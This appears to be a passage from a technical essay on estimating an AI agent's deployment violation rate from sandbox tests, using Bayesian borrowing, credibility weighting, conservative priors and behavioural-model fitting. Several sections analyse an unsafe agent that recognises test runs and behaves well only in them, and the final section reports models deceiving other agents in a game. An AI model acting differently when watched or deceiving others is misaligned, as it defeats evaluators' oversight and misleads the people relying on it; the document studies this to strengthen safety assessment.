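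*Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* proposes choosing the test's threshold to minimise the estimated mean squared error instead of using the conventional 5%. One of Zhang and colleagues' estimators borrows only if the data show that the gap is small, rather than borrowing unless they show that it is large. This is safer, but the required evidence can be hard to obtain. If the developer set the equivalence margin at the break-even gap of one standard error, the two one-sided tests could never establish equivalence, because their 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate and cannot fit within the margin.

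More elaborate rules have the same problem. Tarima, Calderazzo and Homan (2025), in *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing*, compared several methods that adjust the amount of borrowing to the observed gap. None had the lowest error at every true gap, and they conclude that the choice of method must rest on assumptions made independently of the data. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) attributes a similar limit for confidence intervals to Chen and colleagues. Without prior information that the bias is small, an interval that remains valid for every bias can be shorter than the trial-only interval by at most a constant factor.

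### Giving the sandbox reduced weight

Since an assumption about the gap is unavoidable, Bayesian methods make it explicit. The simplest is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the sandbox data to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × deployment likelihood × (sandbox likelihood)^a.

With a = 1, this is full pooling, and with a = 0, the sandbox has no influence. For violation counts, a simply scales the sandbox sample. At a = 0.1, the office agent's 20 violations in 2,000 runs count as 2 in 200. With a flat Beta(1,1) prior and 2 violations in 400 deployment sessions, the posterior mean is

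(1 + 2 + 20a) / (2 + 400 + 2,000a).

| Weight a | Sandbox runs counted | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75% | 0.15% to 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.83% | 0.27% to 1.7% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.96% | 0.61% to 1.4% |

A credible interval contains the parameter with the stated probability, given the model and the prior. At a = 1, the interval is the narrowest but lies furthest from the 0.2% rate the developer later observes. Even at a = 0.1, the interval excludes 0.2%. At a = 0, the estimate exceeds the observed 0.50% only because of the flat prior.

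The weight a can be calculated. Tarima and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, a power prior gives the best possible weighting when a = V_s/(V_s + g²). The formula gives a weight of about 0.55 if a developer expects the office agent's crude rates to differ by 0.2 points, and about 0.17 if the expected difference is 0.5 points. The best weight also falls as the number of sandbox runs grows. Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed weight lets a very large source dominate even when it conflicts with the target data. With 200,000 sandbox runs at a rate of 1.0%, a weight of 0.1 would put the posterior mean at 0.995%.

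The commensurate prior gives each setting its own parameter and assumes that the two are close. In a simple version for the office agent, the developer would:

1. Convert the sandbox rate to log-odds, which gives −4.60 with a standard error of 0.22.
2. Choose s, the standard deviation expected for the difference between the settings in log-odds.
3. Use a prior for deployment centred on −4.60, with variance 0.22² + s².
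4. Combine it with the deployment estimate of −5.29, whose standard error is 0.71, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

With s = 0.2, the developer expects the odds in the two settings to be within a factor of about 1.5 of each other. The sandbox then gets 85% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.90%. With s = 1, the expected range widens to a factor of about 7, the sandbox's weight falls to 32%, and the estimate is 0.63%. The normal approximation is rough with only two violations, but the choice of s clearly matters. In the full method, s has its own prior distribution, and the data help estimate it.

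The robust meta-analytic prior allows for the possibility that the sandbox is irrelevant. It mixes a vague prior with an informative one built from earlier sources. With a single sandbox, the informative part can be the posterior from the sandbox runs. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each part by the probability of the observed deployment data under that part.

Huang, Lee and He (2026) also point out in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* that this protection depends on which vague prior is used. Suppose the developer starts with equal weights on the sandbox prior and a vague prior. The sandbox prior gives a 14% probability to exactly 2 violations in 400 sessions. A flat prior gives only 0.25%, because it spreads its probability evenly over all 401 possible counts, so the sandbox's weight rises to 98%. A better vague prior is Beta(1,99),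 which has a mean of 1% and carries about as much information as 100 runs.

| Vague part | Sandbox weight after 400 sessions | Estimate | Sandbox weight after 2,000 sessions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 98% | 0.95% | 38% | 0.39% |
| Beta(1,99) | 52% | 0.79% | 0.8% | 0.24% |

With the flat prior, the sandbox data still receive more than a third of the weight after 2,000 sessions, although by then a likelihood-ratio test would almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the two rates are equal.

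A hierarchical model extends the idea to many settings. It treats their log-odds as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ν, and estimates both from the data. The estimate for each setting moves towards μ, and it moves further if that setting has little data or if ν is small. Wang and colleagues show that with one source and a known ν, the hierarchical model, the commensurate prior and the power prior are equivalent for normally distributed data. The matching power-prior weight is

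a = V_s / (V_s + 2ν²),

where V_s is now the variance of the sandbox log-odds. The factor of 2 appears because both settings vary around μ. For the office agent's 2,000 sandbox runs, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to expecting the odds in the two settings to differ typically by a factor of about two. That is easier to debate than a bare weight of 0.1.

A hierarchical model, unlike a fixed power prior, limits the weight that sandbox data can receive, however many runs there are. With the same ν and 400 deployment sessions, even an unlimited number of sandbox runs would get only about 53% of the weight.

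### Pooling by similarity in vehicle insurance

Insurers have long had to combine a customer's own short record with the records of others. Their method is credibility weighting, in which the estimate for a unit is

Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, with Z = w/(w + K).

Here w is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and K is the variance within units divided by the variance between them. More experience or larger differences between units increase Z.

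*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies this to Waymo's driverless cars. Its data are 648 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Z | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
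| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so each city's own record gets less than half the weight. Random variation in 74 crashes would not by itself justify moving Austin's rate from 10.2 to 6.1. The weights are also low because rates varied so much within each city between software versions and quarters.

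Jang then drops the assumption that all cities are equally informative about one another and instead measures how similar they are. A small neural network takes data on roads, population and land use, and is trained to place neighbourhoods close together if human drivers have similar crash rates there. Phoenix and Austin score 0.91 out of 1 for similarity, and San Francisco and Boston score 0.87. In the fitted model, a city's estimate draws more on data from similar cities than from dissimilar ones.

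To test the approach, Jang left out one city at a time and measured how well models fitted to the other three predicted its crashes. The measure is the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the actual counts, so higher is better:

| Model | Total log-likelihood over four held-out cities |
|---|---|
| One shared rate | −133.2 |
| Separate city effects, no similarity | −28.2 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
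| Similarity in human crash rates only | −29.6 |
| Similarity in raw features | −30.2 |

Letting estimates differ between cities worked far better than full pooling, but weighting cities by similarity added no measurable improvement. Jang ran simulations in which the learned similarities were correct by design, and found that a single evaluation of this kind would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the learned similarities over similarity in raw features.

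The forecasts for new cities are less convincing. The median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver range from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below Phoenix's 2.9, the lowest rate in the data. The formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, even though the fitted model multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in 99% of crashes. The crash counts also include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, so they overstate liability claims roughly tenfold.

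A developer could use this design by treating customers or products as cities and measuring how similar their tools, tasks and permissions are. The sandbox would be another setting, probably an atypical one.

### Too few settings and slow reactions

Jang's results also show how little a few settings can reveal about the variation between them. In the similarity model, the standard deviation between cities controls how much the model borrows. The prior estimate of this quantity was about 0.40 on the log scale, give or take 0.30. Data from four cities barely changed it, giving 0.38, give or take 0.29. Jang had chosen that prior because a more diffuse one made the forecasts for new cities span several orders of magnitude.

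The problem is worse with one sandbox and one deployment. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between settings would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With four settings, it would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, and with twelve, from 0.71 to 1.7. The developer therefore has to supply most of the information about ν. It can come from the gaps between sandbox and deployment for earlier agents, if the developer has kept comparable records and expects the new agent's gap to be similar. Without such records, the developer can only report results for several plausible values of ν.

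Adaptive weights can also adjust too late, as the mixture with a flat prior did. Detecting a conflict requires deployment data, and by the time there is enough, the developer needs the sandbox data less. An unusual early sample can also distort the weights. If the first 400 sessions happen to contain several violations, the two settings seem to agree, and the method borrows heavily from a sandbox estimate that is wrong.

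Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues review cap the weight given to borrowed data to control false positives, which protects against the worst errors but also reduces the benefit of borrowing. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that strict control of false positives essentially removes the gain in power from borrowing. They also object that a single weight cannot distinguish a difference in the mix of cases from a difference in outcomes. They instead train a neural network on simulated pairs of studies with both kinds of difference. When outcomes differed sharply between sources, the network had up to five times less bias than the best conventional method. It is reliable only for the kinds of mismatch that its simulations covered.

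A developer can account for differences in an agent's task mix by pooling data within each task type and reweighting the results. This still assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox and in deployment on tasks of the same type. A tipping-point analysis, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for trials, shows how wrong that assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the developer will withdraw the office agent if its violation rate could plausibly exceed 0.5%. The pooled and reweighted estimate is 0.25%, with a 95% interval of about 0.10% to 0.40%. For the upper end to reach 0.5%, the deployment rate would have to exceed the sandbox rate by about 0.3 percentage points on ordinary tasks, or by about 2.2 points on uncompletable ones. The 90% intervals from the direct comparisons allow excesses of only about 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively.

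## Bayesian updating from sandbox results to deployment risk

Sandbox tests often record no violations for the most serious behaviours. This does not show that the rate is zero, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the agent. Suppose the office agent's developer runs it 500 times on tasks that give it a reason to send payroll records outside the company, and it never sends them.

### The rule of three

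If the violation rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 500 clean runs, the bound is about 0.6%.

The bound applies only to the sandbox, and only to the average over its tasks. For a single task that the agent ran once, the upper bound is 95%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows that one run per task can greatly overstate an agent's reliability. In a single run on 27 web-search questions, an agent passed 17. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6.

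The rule also shows that demonstrating a very low rate takes a lot of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) cites a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate.

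This kind of confidence means that cars worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the cars are safe enough. To calculate that probability for any system, an assessor also needs a prior.

### An update over kinds of agent

Suppose the developer starts with a probability π that the agent is unsafe. An unsafe agent commits the violation at a rate r when it does not think it is being tested. It recognises a share q of sandbox runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. A safe agent never commits the violation. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives

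P(unsafe) = π(1 − r(1 − q))^n / [π(1 − r(1 − q))^n + 1 − π].

The table uses π = 10%, r = 1% and n = 500.

| How an unsafe agent behaves in the sandbox | Chance of 500 clean runs | Probability that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| As in deployment (q = 0) | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Recognises 99% of runs, each independently | 95% | 9.6% |
| Has a 99% chance of recognising every run, and otherwise recognises none | 99% | 9.9% |

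If the agent behaves the same way in tests and in deployment, the test runs without violations lower the expected violation rate in deployment from 0.1% to 0.0007%. If it recognises 99% of the runs as tests, the expected rate stays near 0.1%.

The formula assumes that, for a given kind of agent, runs are independent both in whether the agent recognises the test and in whether it commits a violation. If recognition is independent, about 50,000 clean runs would lower the probability to 0.07%. But an agent may recognise a test from something every run shares, such as the harness. It would then pass either all the runs or hardly any, and no number of runs would lower the probability below 9.9% (bottom row).

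The developer doesn't know which row applies. If an unsafe agent had a 10% chance of being the kind that recognises 99% of runs, and a 90% chance of behaving in the sandbox as it would in deployment, the posterior would be 1.1%. This is fifteen times the posterior for an agent known to behave the same way in both settings. Modest doubt about whether the agent recognises test runs therefore removes most of the assurance that the 500 runs could provide.

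Recognising a test may also reduce misbehaviour without eliminating it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. However, *SayDo* found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. If an unsafe office agent recognised every run but its violation rate fell only by the same proportion, the posterior would be about 0.5%.

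### Taking the worst prior

The update also assumes that an unsafe agent's rate is exactly 1%, which a developer could rarely justify. The developer might only be able to defend a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the confidence that the rate is at most ε, and suppose the developer wants to claim that it is at most some higher value p. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after n clean runs, the worst prior puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above p. Among the good rates, ε makes a clean record least likely. Among the unacceptable ones, a rate just above p makes it most likely. The developer's confidence in the claim is then at least

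θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If a developer is 90% confident before testing (θ) that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.01% (ε), they need about 830 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% (p). The rule of three requires 3,000. If their prior confidence is only 10%, they need about 5,700. With only this prior belief, no number of clean runs can support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%.

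The worst prior depends on the question. If the developer asks about the expected violation rate instead, the worst unsafe agent has a rate of about 1/n, because of the same trade-off that set the strategic agent's rate in Kovařík and colleagues' game. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the rate is zero and has no view about how the other 10% is spread over nonzero rates. After 500 clean runs, the worst unsafe rate is about 0.2%, and the expected rate could be as high as 0.008%, about eleven times the figure calculated by assuming that an unsafe agent has a 1% rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism.

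"Conservative" here refers only to beliefs about the rate. The calculation still assumes that the same rate applies in tests and in use.

### Reusing evidence after a change of setting

Zhao and colleagues relax that assumption for a car that has driven in City A and is about to enter City B. The assessor states a probability φ that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the assessor is 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers there. Together, that belief and the driving record are just enough for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers in City A.

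| Confidence that City B is no worse (φ) | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a 1% doubt about the new city, the assessor therefore needs another 19 million miles. When φ is below 100%, more evidence from City A eventually increases the number of miles the assessor needs in City B. This is because an extremely long clean record in City A increasingly favours the possibility that City A is exceptionally safe for the car and City B is not, which the assessor must rule out.

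*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar model to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that the summer probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

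They report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the minimum confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. They calculate that 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one.

These figures need an independent derivation before anyone relies on them. The paper omits its proof, and the prior below satisfies all the stated constraints but gives less confidence than the reported minimum.

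| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Posterior after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 84.7% |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 11.2% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same | 4.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 0 |

The claim holds in the top and bottom rows, so the assessor's confidence is 84.7%, not 89.9%. Without the winter evidence, the same prior gives 82.7%, which is also below the reported 84.4%.

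For an agent, the sandbox would be the old setting and deployment the new one. The office agent's developer could argue that deployment is no worse because uncompletable tasks are ten times rarer there, just as bad weather is rarer in summer. The weather argument works because a car drives the same way whether or not anyone is collecting evidence, and the developer would need separate evidence that the agent also behaves the same way in both cases.

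The level of detail in the records can also affect the assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plans and can fail either by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The assessor's conclusions are the same whether or not the log would distinguish these errors until a failure occurs, after which they can differ. In one comparison, after a single failure, an assessor who knew which error had occurred needed about a thousand times as many further failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence as one who knew only that the monitor had failed.

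When prior knowledge is weaker, the better-informed assessor never regains confidence. They consider it possible that an acceptable monitor almost never makes that particular error, so seeing it once is strong evidence that the monitor is unacceptable. Similarly, if an agent's log records only "violation", an assessor might not be able to tell whether the agent opened the wrong file by mistake or copied payroll records on purpose.

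Salako and Muhammad also let the assessor doubt that outcomes are independent. As the clean record grows, the minimum confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. A long clean stretch might only reflect conditions that stayed easy, much as 500 clean runs might reflect a single harness that the agent can recognise.

### Updating as deployment data arrive

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which the uncertainty is too large to justify deployment, but only deployment at scale can resolve it. Developers commonly respond with a staged release, in which each stage completed without incident justifies a larger one.

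Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how large the next stage of deployment can be. They start from a prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault and assume the worst case for everything else. Under these assumptions, the amount of future failure-free operation that a record supports is a fixed multiple of past failure-free operation.

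| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Future operation supported with 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

With a 90% prior, 500 clean deployment sessions would give the office agent's developer 95% confidence that the next 1,500 will also be clean. If they are, the total of 2,000 clean sessions supports the same confidence in another 6,000. This threefold multiple applies to sessions, not to time. If the developer increased traffic tenfold after a clean month, the next three times as many sessions would take about nine days instead of three months.

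A model update changes the agent, so the old record counts for less. The developer can discount that record, as a power prior does. Giving the 500 clean runs a weight of 0.2 makes them count as 100, which raises the probability that the agent is unsafe from 0.07% to 3.9%. Alternatively, the developer can state a probability that the update has made the old evidence irrelevant. If that probability is 20%, and the developer would return to the 10% prior in that case, the overall probability that the agent is unsafe is 2.1%.

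The two options differ more when the record is long. After discounting, 5,000 clean runs count as 1,000, and the probability falls to 0.0005%. With the stated 20% chance that the record is irrelevant, the probability cannot fall below 2%, however many runs the old version completed. Allowing for irrelevance is safer when retraining may have changed the agent's behaviour altogether.

A violation should also change the estimate quickly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann et al., 2026) departs from Bayes' rule to achieve this. In its example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing. One more miss would lower the detection rate only from 95.66% to 95.62%. Under the paper's rule, confidence in a safety claim grows while the system meets a set threshold and drops at once when it doesn't.

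However, Bayesian updating is slow here only because the model assumes that misses occur at a constant rate. In the update over kinds of agent, a single violation raises the probability that the agent is unsafe to 100%, because a safe agent never commits one. A developer can therefore make the estimate change quickly, while still using Bayes' rule, by including in the model the kind of agent they are worried about.

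Monitoring also means checking the data repeatedly. The rule of three remains valid under repeated checks as long as no violations have occurred. If the true rate is r, the bound 3/n is wrong only once n exceeds 3/r, and the chance of reaching that point without a violation is 5%. Once violations occur, each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each session, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. To build one, the developer chooses a distribution of plausible rates in advance, such as the Beta(1,99) distribution from the pooling examples. After each session, they calculate for every candidate rate r

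(probability of the data, averaged over the chosen distribution) / (probability of the data at rate r),

and keep the values of r for which this ratio is below 20. If r is the true rate, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

For the office agent's 4 violations of any kind in 2,000 sessions, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 0.03% to 0.67%, compared with 0.05% to 0.51% for the ordinary interval. A poorly chosen distribution would make the intervals wider but not invalid. The method requires independent sessions and a constant rate, so the developer should start a new sequence after a model update.

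### Confidence in frontier safety cases

In a safety case, a developer has to turn such calculations into a claim that supports a decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that these claims are generally yes-or-no, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and don't state how confident readers should be in them. They distinguish the probability within a claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, a forecaster may claim that it will be sunny all day, and readers can have 95% confidence in that claim if such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. A developer can therefore trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it.

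Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. They expect 95% confidence to be even harder to reach for a full safety case, although several different arguments for the same claim might help.

Even a small remaining doubt can dominate the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with a claimed accident probability of at most one in a billion per use. If the assessor is 99% confident in the claim and the probability could be 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the overall bound is

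0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is about ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. A stricter claim, say one in a trillion, would hardly change the result. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) made the same point with a 10% doubt and an accident probability of 1 in 100, which give a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The office agent's developer faced the same risk before the sandbox runs.

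Clean operation lowers this bound slowly. In another of the paper's examples, an assessor is 80% confident that the accident probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound on the expected probability falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 clean uses.

### Does the prior do the work?

A sceptic can object, with good reason, that these methods mostly return the developer's own assumptions. In the RAND example, conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million clean miles if the assessor is 90% confident in advance that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. In the staged-release table, the 95% confidence over a hundred times the past amount of operation comes almost entirely from the 95% prior, not from the clean record.

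For the 500 clean runs, the effect of the prior depends on how an unsafe agent behaves in tests:

| Prior probability that the agent is unsafe | Posterior if it behaves alike in both settings | Posterior if it independently recognises 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 0.07% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 0.65% | 49% |

If an unsafe agent would behave the same way in the sandbox and in deployment, the clean runs divide the odds that the agent is unsafe by about 152, whatever the prior. If it would recognise 99% of runs as tests and behave safely in them, the clean runs divide the odds by only 1.05. A developer can publish this factor so that readers can apply it to their own priors, which answers part of the objection. But choosing between 152 and 1.05 requires an assumption about how often unsafe agents recognise tests, and a clean sandbox record cannot show which factor is right.

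Evidence for both assumptions has to come from elsewhere. In their paper on doubt, Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. For agents, developers could count how many earlier models with clean sandbox records later committed the same violation in deployment.

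## Experiments that fit behavioural models to agents and change the setting

Researchers can fit a model of an agent's choices in some sandbox settings and test how well it predicts the agent's choices in others. This cannot show whether the agent's behaviour will stay the same in deployment, which is a larger change of setting. But if the fitted coefficients predict poorly even between sandbox settings, a developer has little reason to trust them in deployment.

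### Predicting decisions from beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Three of the questions were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 required a yes-or-no decision.

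Twelve of the decisions came with explicit stakes, in three framings. A prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, state that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone maximising expected value would make the same choice in all three.

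The fitted model assumes that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as the language model's degree of belief. If P is the probability of answering yes to decision j, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = a_j + b_j · log(z / (1 − z)),

with b_j above zero. They estimated the coefficients on about 64% of the cases, used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the result on the remaining 20%. In the test, they inferred z from the likelihood questions to predict the decisions, and the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Adding a second hidden number or allowing a curved relationship did not improve the predictions.

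That test used new cases but familiar questions. To predict answers in a framing that the fitted model had never seen, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate coefficients with shared ones:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β[log(z / (1 − z)) − log(τ / (1 − τ))],

where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. With α = 0 and β = 2, for instance, a model whose belief is 10% would say yes 82% of the time at a threshold of 5%, and 16% of the time at a threshold of 20%.

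Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β to two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, R² was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8, a range they report for the three tests together. Predictions worsened much more for weaker models. Those models also responded differently to equivalent framings, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form.

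This is good evidence that a coefficient can carry over to a new test setting. However, what carried over was the link between belief and decision, and an observer still had to question the model about every new case to infer z. For the best models, asking for one probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Even one question could be a problem in deployment, because asking the office agent how likely anyone was to notice a violation might change what it did next.

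Beliefs also varied between runs on the same case. In an experiment on two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five lines of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability five times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A forecast for a new session would have to average over the reasoning the agent might produce.

A high R² is also weak evidence that a model predicts rare misbehaviour well. Suppose an agent commits violations in 0.2% of sessions and a model predicts 0.4% for every session. The forecast is twice the true rate, but R² is only about 0.002 lower than with the correct rate, because both rates imply that almost all sessions are free of violations. Each of Smolin and Wilder's test sets had about 100 cases, too few to check a rate that low. All their tasks were single decisions, and they leave longer tasks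 to future work.

### When the coefficients change

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the player has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the one biased towards red. The researchers fitted the same behavioural model to 38 agents: 36 language-model configurations, a pooled group of human players, and a program that plays optimally.

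One parameter describes memory. It is zero if the agent weighs all evidence equally, negative if early evidence dominates, and positive if recent evidence does. Another, κ, describes how sharply the final choice follows the evidence. For an agent with perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming button k is proportional to

(p_k)^κ,

where p_k is the correct probability, given the evidence, that button k is the biased one. At κ = 1, the agent's choices match these probabilities, and as κ grows it almost always names the likeliest button. Other parameters cover favourite buttons, repeated choices and attempts to press unavailable buttons.

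To check whether their method could identify these parameters, Guiomar and colleagues simulated games from the fitted values and refitted the model to those games. The method generally recovered the values, but memory was hard to estimate for agents that chose almost at random, because their choices barely depended on what they remembered.

For all 38 agents, the model predicted choices in games left out of the fitting better than the agent's own choice frequencies did. It raised the log probability of a game's choices by an average of 6.29. With about 9.5 choices per game, the model on average gave each actual choice nearly twice the probability that the frequencies gave it.

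The held-out games used the same number of buttons and the same odds, and Guiomar and colleagues note that other versions of the game might call for different strategies. They did vary reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much some models reason before answering. The fitted parameters often changed considerably:

| Model | Memory, low effort | Memory, high effort | κ, low effort | κ, high effort |
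|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.34 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.66 | 1.88 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 1.94 |

Suppose the evidence gives one button a 70% probability and each of the others 10%. Using only the values of κ for GPT-5, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would name the most likely button 55% of the time at low effort and 95% at high effort. A developer who fitted the coefficients at one effort level and deployed the agent at another would therefore make poor predictions, so for this purpose the effort setting is part of the agent, like its harness.

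Changing the prompt can change which behavioural model fits an agent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied mentalization, which means using inferences about other people's beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. They had 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people each play one of two repeated games against a computer. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect.

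With an ordinary prompt, simple reinforcement learning, which favours actions that have earned rewards, was the behavioural model that best fitted GPT-4.1's choices in this game. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to predict the employer's move first, the best-fitting model also accounted for how the employee's choices would influence the employer. For DeepSeek, the same change of prompt shifted the best fit from reinforcement learning to a model that tracks the employer's past choices. The best-fitting models were also different in the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, but the researchers compared mostly different candidate models there, so the difference can't be attributed to the game alone.

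Even the best-fitting model could reproduce an agent's behaviour poorly. Sohail and colleagues simulated whole games from each winning model and checked whether the results were within 5 percentage points of the agent's, the range they treated as practically equivalent. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds, but its fitted model did so in 66%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 4.8% and 59%. Errors can accumulate in a simulation because each simulated choice becomes part of the history for the next, whereas fitting uses the agent's real history for every choice. A developer forecasting an agent's behaviour over a long session would have to run the same kind of simulation.

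Sohail and colleagues also found that differences in the parameters explained differences in people's behaviour. People with a higher value for anticipating their influence on the opponent switched choices more often and earned more. The language-model agents in each group were copies of one model with one prompt, and their estimates hardly varied, so Sohail and colleagues consider these relationships interpretable only for humans.

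One set of coefficients might describe all the similar copies, so their similarity does not by itself prevent transport. But comparing the copies cannot show how behaviour would change if a parameter changed. To learn that, an evaluator has to vary conditions such as the perceived chance of detection in the earlier logistic example.

### Deception in games

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models deceive other agents without being told to. Four agents, each running a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent earns 2 points if it is alone in one of them, 1 point if it shares the room with one other agent, and nothing if three or more are there. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and it can earn the maximum either by keeping quiet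 or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where.

Each of eight models played as the informed agent 49 times against the same mixture of opponents. 73% of runs were deceptive, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. With only 49 runs per model, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra is 2% to 17%.

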